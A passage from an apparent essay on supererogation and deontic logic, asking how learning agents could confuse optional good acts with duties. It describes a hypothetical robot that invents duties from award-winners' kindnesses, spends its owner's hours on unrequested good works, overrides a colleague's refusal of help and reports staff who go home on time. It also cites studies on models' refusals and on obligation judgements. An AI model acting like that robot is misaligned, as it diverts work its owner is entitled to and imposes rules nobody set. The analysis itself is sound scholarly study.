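Von Wright showed that the two are less symmetrical than they look. Natural liberty causes no logical trouble, since an act and its omission can both be permitted. He treats it as a norm that an authority may or may not adopt, and that permits every act no other rule mentions. Once an authority adopts it, every act is subject to norm, so by his definition even these acts become strongly permitted.

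Residual prohibition can lead to a contradiction. If the storeroom's rules permit neither whistling nor keeping quiet, both are forbidden, and the visitor cannot comply. Von Wright solves this by applying the principle only to doing things, so whistling is forbidden and keeping quiet is permitted. Scheutz and Little's program could get stuck in the same way in a position no demonstrator had visited.

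Which principle people adopt depends on the rules they learn. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) found that people who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, while those who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) predicted how people would fill the gaps from "pedagogical sampling", the idea that learners expect a teacher to know the rules and to choose the most informative examples. If hotel guests may use all but two rooms, it is quicker to tell them which two are out of bounds, so guests who hear only those prohibitions can infer that they may use the rest. If they instead hear a short list of rooms they may use, they can infer that the others are out of bounds.

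In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated this work and added obligations. Their 120 adult participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where older mice taught the others a book of only two rules. Depending on the group, the rules allowed, forbade or required mice to visit the red and yellow barns. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how far it was permissible, obligatory and forbidden for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. The researchers also asked 103 children aged 4 to 6 whether it was okay for Marky to go in.

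| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults: permissible | Adults: forbidden | Adults: obligatory | Children who answered "okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 | 11 of 34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 | 25 of 35 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 | 10 of 33 |

After learning two permissions, the adults treated the green barn as forbidden, but after learning two prohibitions, they treated it as permitted. Neither adults nor children tended to infer that Marky had to go there, whichever rules they had learned.

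Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer natural liberty from obligations, while children infer residual prohibition, but the evidence about adults is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The adults' average rating for "permissible" was 4.02, which was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, although their average for "forbidden" was reliably below it. The permissibility ratings also had a standard deviation of 2.27, close to the largest possible for that average on a six-point scale. Many adults must therefore have chosen ratings near one end or the other, which means they disagreed about what the two duties implied.

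This disagreement is understandable, because a list of duties gives little indication of how many other acts are allowed. A parent who tells a child to brush her teeth and feed the cat is probably not forbidding everything else, whereas a nurse who tells a patient to take one red pill and one yellow pill probably does mean that he should not add a green one.

The children leaned more clearly towards residual prohibition, with 23 of 33 saying the green barn was not okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may enforce norms strictly or confuse what one ought to do with what one can do. But they had not finished collecting data, and the overall differences between the three groups of children fell just short of statistical significance, although the effect of the rules varied with age.

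All these participants learned rules, and none of them saw a mouse go anywhere. Closure principles apply to a list of norms, so a learner who has only a record of visits cannot use them. The reasoning about teachers does not apply either, because an older mouse who explains the rules chooses what to mention, while a mouse who goes to the red barn for grain is not trying to tell newcomers anything about the green one. A learner who treats each observed visit as a stated permission, and then adds residual prohibition, will conclude that the green barn is forbidden just because nobody has gone there.

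Olson and colleagues consider it reasonable to forbid a program to share sensitive information about a user unless the user has allowed this, but to let the program do simple things like walking or sitting unless someone has objected. Their program, SocialBot, answers questions about what its users like, so it uses residual prohibition. If a user, Karli, has told SocialBot that she likes studying AI but has not allowed it to pass this on, it refuses to tell anyone who asks.

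SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, but the researchers had labelled the correct answers themselves, and some of the labels are debatable. In one dialogue, a user called Plato forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then tells it, "You may share my preferences about juice." Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the answer labelled correct is "I can't say." SocialBot lets a permission override an earlier ban only if the ban covers everything the permission does. Here the ban stands because it covers only sharing with Socrates, while the permission covers sharing with anyone. Many people would still take Plato's second remark as an exception to his first.

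The program also treats an obligation as only a permission. If Karli insists that the program must share her health conditions with her children, it may answer when they ask, but it will not volunteer the information. This is enough for a program that only checks whether a planned action is allowed, but it does not distinguish what Karli requires from what she would merely accept.

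## Supererogation: good acts that no one is required to do

Karli may also be grateful for things she would never require, such as a neighbour sitting with her through a night in hospital. Outside religious thought, philosophers rarely discussed such acts directly until 1958, when J. O. Urmson published the essay "Saints and Heroes".

### Urmson's soldier and doctor

In Urmson's best-known case, soldiers are practising with live hand grenades when one of them lets a grenade slip. Another soldier throws himself on it and dies, shielding the rest of the squad. As Archer explains in *Heroic Supererogation*, Urmson thinks this was not a duty because nobody could reasonably have demanded it of the soldier, and nobody could have blamed him for not doing it.

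Urmson also describes a doctor who volunteers to treat patients in a plague-ridden city. Nobody could reproach other doctors for staying away, but a doctor who already has patients in the city has a duty to them. If he stays while most of his colleagues flee, he is a hero for doing that duty. He and the volunteer might work on the same ward, and a list of who treated plague patients would show no difference between them.

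Urmson attacked the division of acts into duties, wrongs and morally indifferent acts, such as choosing mint ice cream over vanilla. The soldier's act is none of these. In traditional deontic logic it can be classified as optional, but so can the choice of ice cream.

Thirty years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Urmson felt that his scheme of four categories was still too simple, like the scheme of three it had replaced. He still thought that heroic acts had special moral value without being duties, but he no longer wanted one term for both heroism and ordinary considerateness. This variety makes the category hard to learn from behaviour, since falling on a grenade looks nothing like holding a door open.

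### Heyd's four conditions

The philosopher David Heyd gave an influential definition in his book *Supererogation* (1982). White, Samuel and Thomas (2022), in *Exploring and Expanding Supererogatory Acts*, list his four conditions:

1. The act is neither obligatory nor forbidden.
2. Omitting it is not wrong and deserves neither sanction nor criticism.
3. The act is morally good, both for its intended consequences and in itself.
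4. The person does it voluntarily for someone else's good, which makes it meritorious.

The soldier meets all four conditions. If he had tripped and fallen on the grenade, his comrades would have been just as safe, but he would not have met the last one.

Small favours can also meet the conditions, even when they take little effort. Horgan and Timmons (2010) discuss a woman called Olivia, who could do a kindness by calling Mary. If Olivia doesn't call and her husband asks why, she can say that she didn't feel like it. That explains why she didn't call but doesn't excuse it, and she needs no excuse. She would need one if she had promised to call. Similarly, a lift to the airport in the middle of the night is normally a favour, but a driver who has promised one can't cancel just because he doesn't feel like it.

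Forgiveness is a harder case. White and colleagues note that forgiveness is supererogatory only when punishment would have been justified. A judge who spares someone an absurdly harsh penalty under a badly written law may only be doing what justice requires. Brinkmann gives a clearer example of supererogatory forgiveness, in which a torture victim forgives tormentors who feel no regret. If the offender has apologised sincerely, many people think forgiveness is a duty. If they are right, it fails the first two conditions.

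An observer also has little to count when someone forgives, because forgiveness consists largely of not reacting. Even if the neighbour on Ana's street started recording complaints, the log would look the same for a lender who forgave a late return as for one who never noticed it.

Philosophers disagree about how much the fourth condition requires. A man who dives in to save a drowning swimmer may also hope to get into the newspapers. White and colleagues distinguish his intention (to save the swimmer) from his motive (publicity). They report one view that the motive affects only what people should think of the man, and the rescue can still be supererogatory. Others hold that nothing done for personal glory is supererogatory.

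### Why the best act might not be a duty

The soldier could have done nothing morally better, which makes it hard to see why he was free not to do it. The argument that he was not free, known as the paradox of supererogation, runs as follows:

1. A supererogatory act is morally better than the permitted alternatives.
2. If an act is morally best, the moral reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it.
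3. People have a duty to do whatever the weightiest moral reasons favour.
4. So the supposedly supererogatory act is a duty, which contradicts Heyd's first condition.

The most popular reply is that loss or risk to the person acting limits their duty. The political philosopher John Rawls held that supererogatory acts would normally be duties if they did not involve such loss or risk. This fits the soldier well, since he would have had a duty to save the squad if he could have done so safely by kicking the grenade into a pit. But it does not explain Olivia's case well, because calling Mary would take her only a few minutes.

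If the burden of an act can cancel the duty to do it, that burden affects both quantities in the u + n model. Suppose that 98% of passers-by would pull a child from a shallow pond, but only 10% would attempt a rescue from a flooded river. If the river rescue is supererogatory, norm pressure falls from 3 to 1 and inclination falls by 4.09. If it is still a duty, norm pressure stays at 3 and inclination falls by 6.09. Both accounts fit the two rates exactly. *Supererogation and Duty* (Kamm and Heyd, 2023) also considers how acts that are usually duties can become supererogatory, so a learner cannot assume that "rescuing a child" always belongs to the same category.

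Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, proposed that people sometimes have permission to disregard even conclusive reasons for an act. On this view, the soldier may set aside the reasons for saving his comrades to live his own life, and he acts supererogatorily if he acts on those reasons anyway. Douglas Portmore argues instead that non-moral reasons, such as the soldier's interest in staying alive, can stop moral reasons from creating a duty. Critics object that this seems to make heroism irrational, and that a moral theory should not encourage people to act irrationally.

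Horgan and Timmons reject the third step even for acts that involve little sacrifice. They think some moral reasons give an act merit without requiring anyone to do it. Olivia's reason for calling Mary is of this kind, so she deserves credit if she acts on it but is not obliged to. They support this by describing how such choices feel. Olivia does not feel that the call is demanded of her, though she would if she had promised to make it. This is some evidence that supererogatory acts exist, but it does not explain why Mary's situation gives Olivia only a chance to be kind, while a drowning child's situation creates a duty.

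*Heroes and Jerks*, a 2026 handbook chapter, argues that a person sometimes should, for moral reasons, do something that morality does not require. Everyday uses of "ought" support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts telling someone that they ought to see an exhibition, which is advice, with telling them that they ought to attend a faculty meeting, which may be a demand.

Heyd goes further and treats the freedom to refuse as part of what makes these acts valuable. If victims had to forgive, forgiveness would no longer be a gift. On this view there is no paradox, because making the act a duty would remove some of its value.

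### Views that deny the category

Some philosophers accept the argument and conclude that no act is supererogatory. Luther had earlier reached a similar conclusion on religious grounds. Catholic doctrine held that saints did more than God commanded, and that the Church could use their surplus merit to help sinners. Luther replied that nobody, not even a saint, can do everything God requires, so there is no surplus. Classical utilitarianism also leaves little room for supererogation, because it requires people always to do whatever produces the most good overall.

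In 1991, Susan Hale argued that every morally good act is a duty. In her view, someone who could spend her savings on a pleasant holiday or on relieving suffering in Africa has a duty to give the money away, because she has no competing duty to take the holiday. Hale also agrees with heroes who say they only did their duty. In *Must We Be Perfect* (2021), Fritts and Miller add that supererogation does not follow from any of the main ethical theories, that the intuitions supporting it are open to doubt, and that a theory without it is simpler. But simplicity is a poor reason to prefer a theory that wrongly implies that the soldiers who stayed where they were failed in their duty.

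In 'Saints and Heroes', a 1982 reply to Urmson, Elizabeth Pybus argues that people who sincerely praise the soldier on moral grounds commit themselves to the view that everyone ought to be like him. She means that everyone should be as brave as they can in whatever way their own lives require, not that everyone should throw themselves on grenades. An agoraphobic person who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may be just as brave as the soldier.

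Pybus's argument depends on the premise that nobody can hold a moral ideal without some obligation to pursue it, which Urmson denies. Even if she is right, a duty to be brave does not obviously include a duty to fall on this particular grenade. The soldier's act could still be good but optional, even if the courage behind it was required.

If no acts are supererogatory, a learner has one fewer category to recover, but the counts are no more informative. One of the Bayesian learners described earlier was given a rate of 2% and assigned a probability of 35% to "supererogatory" and 14% to "obligatory". If its designers came to agree with Hale, they could reclassify the supererogatory acts as duties that most people neglect, which would raise the probability of "obligatory" to 49% without any new data. Counts could not show whether Hale was right either, because she and Urmson could agree on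 how many soldiers fall on grenades.

### Imperfect duties and sets of acts

Hale classifies the acts that others call supererogatory under imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as Ana's duty to return the car by noon, specifies what a person must do. An imperfect duty leaves more to the person's choice but is no less binding. Someone with an imperfect duty to give to charity may decide which causes to support and when, but she violates the duty if she never gives anything.

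Suppose Bea belongs to a religious community whose members have promised to make at least three gifts to charity a year. Carl has made no such promise, and his income is so low that nobody would think he had a duty to give. Last year, each of them gave £20 in March, July and November. Their records are identical, even though Bea's gifts were required and Carl's went beyond any duty.

Even someone who knew about Bea's promise could not name a month in which she had to give. In March she could have waited until April, and in November until December. Of the 4,096 possible patterns of giving or not giving across twelve months, 4,017 include at least three gifts. In the notation of deontic logic, OB (Bea gives in at least three months) is true, but OB (Bea gives in March) is false. A gift in a particular month becomes obligatory only when she can no longer keep her promise without it, as would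 have happened in December if she had skipped November.

If Bea also gives £20 in December, she does more than her duty, but it is hard to say which gift was the extra one. The December gift came last, but she may have planned it since January and made the July gift on impulse. Brinkmann solves this by attributing supererogation to sets of acts. The four gifts together go beyond the duty, so nobody has to single one out. A learner that labels each gift separately cannot represent this.

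Some interpreters of Kant would say that even the fourth gift does not go beyond duty. On their reading, the imperfect duty is to adopt other people's welfare as an aim, and someone who gives more often is still only acting on that aim. Portmore thinks people can exceed such a duty by adopting better attitudes than it requires, such as by being more compassionate than a just person has to be. On either view, counting gifts does not show an observer where duty ends.

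An observer can learn more from the pattern of giving across many people than from the overall rate. If each person had an independent 25% chance of giving each month, about 39% would give fewer than three times in a year. An observer who followed a hundred people for a year and found that all of them gave at least three times could rule out independent giving at that rate. But the pattern might come from a promise like Bea's, or from a charity's donation form whose smallest option is three payments a year.

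### Rare heroism and common kindness

Counting how often acts occur can misclassify supererogatory acts in either direction. Heroic acts are rare, so a learner that associates rarity with prohibition may classify them as forbidden. Scheutz and Little's program would forbid falling on a grenade unless its demonstrations included someone doing so. A person who watched a soldier do this might conclude only that he was eccentric.

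Heroism is rare partly because few soldiers ever face a loose grenade and most of those who do are afraid. It is also rare because, as Pybus points out, throwing oneself on the grenade would be pointless if everyone did it. One soldier in a squad of ten is enough, so the rate need not exceed 10% even if all ten are willing. The same is true of much volunteering. If Karli needs one neighbour to sit with her overnight and twenty are willing, nineteen will stay at home.

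A good deed can appear in a record as a broken duty. Horgan and Timmons describe someone who stops on the way to an appointment to help a driver who has run out of petrol. They think the help can be supererogatory even though it means missing the appointment. A log of appointments would show only that the person did not turn up.

Observers can make the opposite error when a kindness is common. If 95% of people hold the door for someone whose hands are full, an observer may conclude that they are obliged to. The word "expected" adds to the confusion because it can mean either predicted or required. Someone whose neighbours always bring soup when she is ill can predict that they will bring it again, but she has no right to complain if they don't.

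In later work, Horgan and Timmons identify acts that fall between these cases. They hold that showing gratitude for a gift is morally expected but not a duty. A person earns no praise for showing gratitude but deserves blame for failing to show it. If they are right, some common courtesies do not meet Heyd's second condition and do not fit neatly into any of the four categories.

### Motive, cost and the freedom to refuse

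Merit distinguishes supererogatory acts from merely permitted ones, but observers cannot detect it by counting how often people act. Merit depends on motive, sacrifice and the freedom to refuse, and none of these consistently makes acts more common or rarer.

Suppose the local paper begins printing the names of donors to a hospital appeal, and the share of households that give rises from 20% to 40%. Some of the new donors may have learned about the appeal from the list and wanted to help the patients. Others may have wanted their neighbours to see their names. The rise would be the same whichever motive was more common, but the merit of the gifts would differ.

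Acts that demand a large sacrifice are usually rarer and often have more merit, but some may have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a definition by Claire Benn that allows for this. An act is supererogatory if it is better for the beneficiary than some permitted alternative, and at least as good as every permitted alternative that demands no greater sacrifice. Suppose a man spends £20 on flowers for a friend who has no food in the house. The flowers are better than nothing, but £20 of groceries would have been better still, so the flowers are not supererogatory. Someone who only counted gifts would not distinguish the flowers from the groceries.

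The freedom to refuse matters because a forced act earns little or no merit. Staff at a bakery decide privately whether to contribute to a collection for a sick colleague, and 90% do. At a bank, the manager hints that anyone who refuses will not be promoted, and 90% also contribute. The bakery's staff have been generous, but many of the bank's staff may only have been protecting their careers. If the manager left and the bank's rate fell to 30%, an observer who had never heard the hints might think the staff had become less generous, or that a duty to contribute had ended.

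## Agents that treat optional good acts as duties

The bakery's staff gave voluntarily, but a newcomer who saw nine in ten of them contribute might conclude that they had to. Learners are more likely to make this mistake when the people they watch are unusually good.

Suppose Rosa, who manages a community centre, orders a robot to keep the accounts and do repairs. To make the robot behave well, the supplier trains it on records of people who have won awards for kindness. In one set of records, 95 of 100 award-winners stay late to help a colleague who has fallen behind at the end of a shift, so the robot classes staying as a duty.

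### How good examples become duties

Among ordinary staff, perhaps 20% would stay. If staying is supererogatory, with the illustrative norm pressure of +1, the u + n model gives ordinary staff an inclination of −2.39 and the award-winners one of 1.94. A learner that knows how ordinary people feel about staying late, but doesn't know that it is watching award-winners, will calculate a norm pressure of 5.33, well above the +3 for a duty. Knowing people's inclinations usually helps to identify a norm, but here it leads the learner to mistake an optional act for a duty.

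Developers have good reason to choose whose behaviour a robot learns from, because a robot that learned from everyone would pick up common dishonesty as well as decency. *MORAL* (2022), for example, presents a method that learns social norms from expert demonstrations. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) warn in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* that an agent that observes people may learn their habits, which need not be ethical. Choosing better people removes many bad habits from the data, but it also adds good acts that are not obligatory.

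An agent can make the same error without any demonstrations if its designers equate the right act with the best one. In reinforcement learning, a policy determines what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, propose that such an agent ought to take an action if it is part of the optimal policy. They treat morality the same way, using a separate reward function. On this view, if staying late earns five points of moral reward, going home earns none, and nothing else differs, the robot does wrong by leaving. Only acts that tie for best are optional, like Ana's two routes. The reward ranks acts as better or worse but sets no threshold below which a less good act becomes wrong.

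Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that some acts are good without being obligatory. But they define an aligned agent as one that always respects moral norms and acts "in the most praiseworthy way possible", and they put this ahead of the agent's own objective. In their main example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path and should take it to a bin, even though this delays it. This is reasonable for one bag, but if every further bag earned more praise, an agent that met their definition might spend the day clearing the street.

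*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests selecting policies that reach a minimum threshold on each virtue, which could leave more room for optional good acts. Once Rosa's robot had been helpful enough for the week, further help would be optional. Somebody would still have to set the threshold, and it cannot be derived from counts of what award-winners do.

### Thirty hours a week

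Rosa has the robot for 40 hours a week and bought it to do accounts and repairs, which take 25. The supplier has also taught it ten kindnesses, including staying late, visiting a care home and walking dogs for people who are ill, and each takes three hours a week. If the kindnesses are optional, Rosa can choose five of them to fill the 15 spare hours. If they are duties, they take up 30 hours and leave only ten for the accounts and repairs.

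The supplier took its examples of each kindness from a different group of award-winners. Someone known for visiting the care home may not have stayed to help a colleague who fell behind, and perhaps nobody in the records spent more than six hours a week helping others. The robot may therefore have adopted a standard that none of its examples met.

An award-winner who spends Saturday with a lonely neighbour gives up her own time, whereas the robot gives up hours that belong to Rosa. If the centre's bills go unpaid as a result, the robot has failed in a real duty because of acts that nobody required.

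The robot also judges other people by its standard. If Rosa asks it to report staff who neglect their duties, it will report the 80% who go home on time. If a colleague explains that he wanted to see a film, the robot will find him at fault, although he needs no excuse, just as Olivia needed none for not calling Mary. It may also see little reason to thank the 20% who stay, since in its view they only did what they owed.

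### When costs rise or help is unwelcome

Suppose heavy snow is forecast and anyone who stays late will miss the last bus. A person who was staying as a favour can change her mind, however small the burden of staying. Someone with a duty to stay needs an excuse, and inconvenience is not usually enough, though a very heavy burden can excuse her from the duty or outweigh it.

Suppose Ben, the colleague who is behind, says he would rather finish alone. Some real duties end when the other person says so, as when someone releases a friend from a promise. But the robot has learned a duty to stay whenever a colleague is behind. If nobody in the records turned help down, it has had no chance to learn that Ben can refuse, so it stays and Ben has to work with an unwanted helper.

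Treating kindness as a duty can also produce too much of it. If each of Karli's twenty willing neighbours believed they personally had to sit with her overnight, all twenty would come.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. This finding concerns rules that someone has imposed, so it does not show that models would insist on doing an unwanted favour.

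### When two kindnesses conflict

Let p be "the robot gives Ben an hour of Friday evening" and q be "the robot gives Cara the whole of Friday evening". Both would be kind, but q rules out p. If the robot treats both as duties, a contradiction follows in standard deontic logic:

1. OB p, because helping Ben is a duty.
2. OB q, because helping Cara is a duty.
3. q entails not-p, so "if q, then not-p" is a logical truth.
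4. In standard deontic logic, every logical truth is obligatory, so OB (if q, then not-p).
5. If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is too, then so is its second half. From steps 2 and 4, therefore, OB not-p.
6. Steps 1 and 5 together give OB p and OB not-p, which breaks the rule that obligations do not conflict.

Step 4 looks strange, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that logicians accept it mostly for convenience. Here it is used to show that a duty extends to whatever the required act logically implies.

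No contradiction follows if both acts are merely allowed. The robot may help Ben, but it may also help Cara all evening and so leave Ben without help. Both p and not-p are then permitted.

Most real conflicts come from circumstances. If Ben and Cara need help at the same time in different buildings, logic alone does not rule out helping both, so step 3 fails. But standard deontic logic combines the two duties into one duty to help both. If people can only have duties they are able to fulfil, the contradiction returns, because no one can be in both buildings at once. Ten duties make 45 pairs, any of which might conflict when time is short.

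Giving up the no-conflict principle does not solve the problem by itself. The duty to help Ben and the duty not to help him would still combine into a duty to both help him and not help him, which is a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, so everything would become obligatory, including burning down the centre. Some logicians prevent this by no longer combining duties, by limiting which consequences of a duty are also duties, or by changing the rule that a contradiction implies everything.

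These repairs can also block sensible conclusions. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has conflicting duties about meeting Jones, a duty to visit Tom, and a duty to give Tom a letter if he visits. He clearly ought to give Tom the letter, but this does not follow in the repaired logics. More recent "adaptive" logics suspend the usual rules only for the duties that conflict.

Another solution is to rank duties. A parent who is due at a lunch meeting has a stronger duty to take a choking child to hospital so, all things considered, only the duty to the child remains. The robot could likewise put the accounts first and then choose the five most valuable kindnesses.

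However, an outweighed duty may still give an agent reason to apologise. As Knoks and Slavkovik point out, someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child may feel that she should apologise, because her promise still mattered. The robot would have five outweighed duties every week, so it might apologise to five people it had not wronged.

### Arguments about how much duty can demand

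Urmson's case for a modest idea of duty was largely practical. As Pybus summarises it, duty is the minimum that people need in order to live together, and others can exact it like a debt. A code that everyone has to follow must therefore be within ordinary people's reach. Urmson compared an over-demanding code to the American prohibition of alcohol, which was so demanding that people routinely broke it and came to respect the law less. Similarly, if a robot keeps telling staff that they must work late, they may start to ignore its reminders about fire doors. Archer reports Claire Benn's related suggestion that demanding too much may make people behave worse overall.

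In her 1982 essay "Moral Saints", the philosopher Susan Wolf defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and argues that such moral perfection is not an especially good ideal for a human life. A moral saint would have no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve a tennis stroke. Some attractive qualities, such as a sarcastic wit, also fit badly with always looking for the best in people.

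This objection applies even to an agent that regards every kindness as optional but always chooses the kindest act. A robot has no hobbies of its own to give up, but if it managed Rosa's diary and filled every free evening with good works, she would have to live like a saint or keep overruling it.

Peter Singer argued in 1972 for a very demanding view of morality, on which people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins a pair of shoes. For most well-off people, a donation that could save a child in another country is no greater a sacrifice. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty rather than charity.

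Singer also replied to Urmson that the line between duty and charity that gives the best results depends on how people would react to it, and that their reactions depend on the standards they are used to. A demand to give away half of one's income sounds absurd in a society that considers 5% generous, but it might not elsewhere. This weakens the comparison with prohibition, although it does not show that a stricter code would work.

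Even if Singer is right, his argument does not support the robot's method of inferring duties from how many people do something. On his principle, giving to famine relief would be a duty even if only 2% of people did it, and helping Ben with his filing would not become a duty just because 95 award-winners had stayed late. The principle might also require the robot to drop most of its ten kindnesses to do something more useful.

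### Children, adults and distant strangers

Singer holds that distance makes no difference to a duty to help. *Does Distance Matter?* (Marshall and Wilks, 2024) reports two studies of whether people agree, with about 400 American adults and children aged 5 to 9. Participants saw pairs of strangers who lived either within walking distance of each other or a plane journey apart. The strangers also had either the same or different tastes in food, music and games, and in the second study they belonged to named groups. For each pair, participants said whether one stranger would "have to" help if she was able to and the other needed it.

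The table gives the estimated probability that a participant answered "yes". The younger children were up to about seven and a half.

| | Younger children | Older children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, all pairs | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| Second study, all pairs | 59% | 30% | 10% |
| Both studies, living close together | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Both studies, living far apart | 50% | 6% | 2% |

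Younger children called helping obligatory much more often than adults did, and distance made less difference to their answers. When they said that someone had to help, they usually mentioned how serious the need was, saying, for example, "he looks sad". Older children who said that no one had to help often appealed to freedom, and one said people are "free to say no".

Marshall and Wilks suggest that children may first learn a simple rule that helping is right, perhaps from adults who tell them to share, and only later learn its limits. Applying the rule without those limits resembles the robot's error, but the children had not seen how often anyone helped, so the study does not show that they inferred a duty from frequency.

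Despite the low figures for adults, they might still blame someone who let a child drown. The question left the need unspecified, and Marshall and Wilks cite earlier evidence that people are more likely to see a duty in urgent cases. Culture also matters, since an earlier survey found that Indian students felt more responsible for donating bone marrow than American students did. The results don't settle who is right. Singer could say that the younger children were closer to the truth and that people learn to excuse themselves as they grow up.

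### Heroes who say they only did their duty

Asking the award-winners whether they had to stay may not correct the robot, because people who do remarkable things often say that they had to do them. Archer describes John Weidner, who helped Jewish people escape from the Nazis at great risk to himself. When asked whether he had acted extraordinarily well, Weidner said no, he had done his duty.

Archer's other examples are less clear. Wesley Autrey, who jumped onto the New York subway tracks to save a man from an approaching train, said he had done what he felt was right, but supererogatory acts are also right. Daniel Inouye, who kept directing his troops in an attack after a grenade had shattered his arm, spoke of his "obligation", but he was an army officer on a mission and may have had one.

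Some philosophers take such statements at face value. Hale and Stephen Finlay argue that heroes are probably better judges of morality than the people watching them. Annas (2015), in *Virtue and Heroism*, is among those who find it odd to admire heroes as moral examples while believing they misunderstand their own duties.

Others think the heroes are mistaken, or too modest to say what they believe. Archer and Michael Ridge suggest that a hero's moral goals can become so closely tied to her own interests that she mistakes an optional act for a duty, which would make the error a side effect of a virtue.

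Heroes who say they had to act may also be describing a kind of necessity other than duty. Raoul Wallenberg, who rescued Jewish people in Hungary, said that he had "no choice". On one account, which draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, such a statement means that the speaker could not have acted otherwise, given the kind of person he is. It does not imply that anyone else would have been wrong to stay at home.

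Finally, the same act may be a duty for the person who does it but optional for someone looking on. Vanessa Carbonell argues that people who know more about others' suffering can have more demanding duties. A neighbour who has seen how frightened Karli is at night might have a duty to sit with her, while one who has only heard that she is unwell would not.

The robot's rule for all staff would be correct only if Hale and Finlay are right and their view extends from rescues to working late. On Carbonell's account, some award-winners may have had a duty to stay, but the robot would be wrong to apply that duty to everyone. If the award-winners meant only that they could not have done otherwise, asking them would reinforce the robot's mistake.

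Many people who rescued Jews from the Nazis said they could not have forgiven themselves for doing nothing, and many felt great satisfaction afterwards. A learner that relied on their reports to judge how great a sacrifice helping is would underestimate the sacrifice for everyone else.

### Tests of trained models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether trained AI models treat optional good acts as required. The closest is *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025), which gave 15 language models a questionnaire about utilitarian views. Part of the questionnaire measures "impartial beneficence", the view that people should promote everyone's good equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice. One statement in this part is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere.

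Members of the public averaged 3.65 on this part, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten of the models scored reliably higher, with one small model, Gemma 1.1 7B, reaching 6.14. But GPT-4 scored 3.64, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.15 and Claude 3 Opus 3.13. The larger models generally gave less demanding answers than the smaller ones, and all of these models are now old.

A model may score high on the benchmark without treating kindness as a duty. A sample of the benchmark's additional statements in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes one that calls giving away much of one's income "praiseworthy". Someone would agree with that statement whether they considered such giving supererogatory or a duty.

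A direct test would ask separately about doing an act and not doing it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) came close to this format with Delphi, an earlier program that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions. One item in its questionnaire asks whether a person must sacrifice a leg to save someone's life. The researchers turned this into two scenarios, one where the person makes the sacrifice and one where they refuse. If a model praised the sacrifice but did not condemn the refusal, that would suggest it treats the sacrifice as supererogatory. The researchers, however, used the pairs to measure how far Delphi agreed with utilitarianism.

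Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that models' judgements of obligation depend heavily on wording. They gave six models everyday scenarios that involved no obligation. Without words such as "must" or "should", the models classified at most 4% of them as obligations. With such words, the figure rose to between 54% and 98%. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90, while people's rose from 1.90 to 3.33.

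A model that reacts this way might record staying as a duty just because an award-winner said "I had to stay". The experiment does not quite establish this, because its main question was whether a sentence was "deontic", and a sentence containing "must" arguably is, even if it is false. But the effect remained when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence expressed an obligation.

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deontic Gap* that AI-generated text used "should" and "have to" less often than people's writing did. A model can treat a favour as a duty without using either phrase, so this is only weak evidence against over-demandingness.

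### The opposite error and its costs

An agent can also treat duties as optional. If Rosa's robot learned from ordinary staff, only 60% of whom record the temperature of the centre's fridge, it might conclude that the checks are optional. People who depend on the food being safe could then not rely on the checks being done, and the robot might expect thanks whenever it did one.

Park and colleagues also found signs of this error. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of obligations in scenarios that contained no word like "must". Some smaller models recognised far more.

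Agents may also classify an act correctly and still act wrongly. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested OLMo-3, a language model, in scenarios that pressured it to do something it had judged wrong. It did the act in 19% of cases, in 58% when an operator explicitly ordered it to, and in 10% when the pressure was removed. The researchers had selected these scenarios partly by how the model behaved in them, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in general.

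Which error costs more depends on the act. Let P be the probability that an act is a duty, F the cost of treating it as one when it is optional, and M the cost of treating it as optional when it is a duty. Treating the act as a duty has the lower expected cost when

P > F / (F + M).

Suppose staying late takes the robot three hours, and Ben loses one hour if it fails to stay when it should. Then F is 3 and M is 1, so the robot should treat staying as a duty only if the probability that it is one is above 75%. A fridge check takes five minutes, but missing a required one might cause food poisoning, and the harm is equivalent on average to losing 100 hours. The threshold for the check is therefore about one in 1,200.

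The calculation covers one act at a time, so it understates the combined burden of false duties. Rosa's robot can fit five unnecessary kindnesses into its spare hours, but the sixth takes time away from the accounts.

It also leaves out blame. The robot can spend a few minutes checking the fridge every day, just in case, without deciding that everyone else must do the same. If it reports a colleague for skipping the check, the colleague suffers for any mistake, and a probability of one in 1,200 is far too low to justify that.

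## Evidence that can separate the categories, and its limits

The supplier could have corrected one of the robot's mistakes by checking whether anyone complained about the five award-winners who went home on time. Suppose staying late was a duty and colleagues complain half the time when someone fails to do it. The chance of no complaint about any of the five would then be 1 in 32, so silence would be good evidence that staying was optional.

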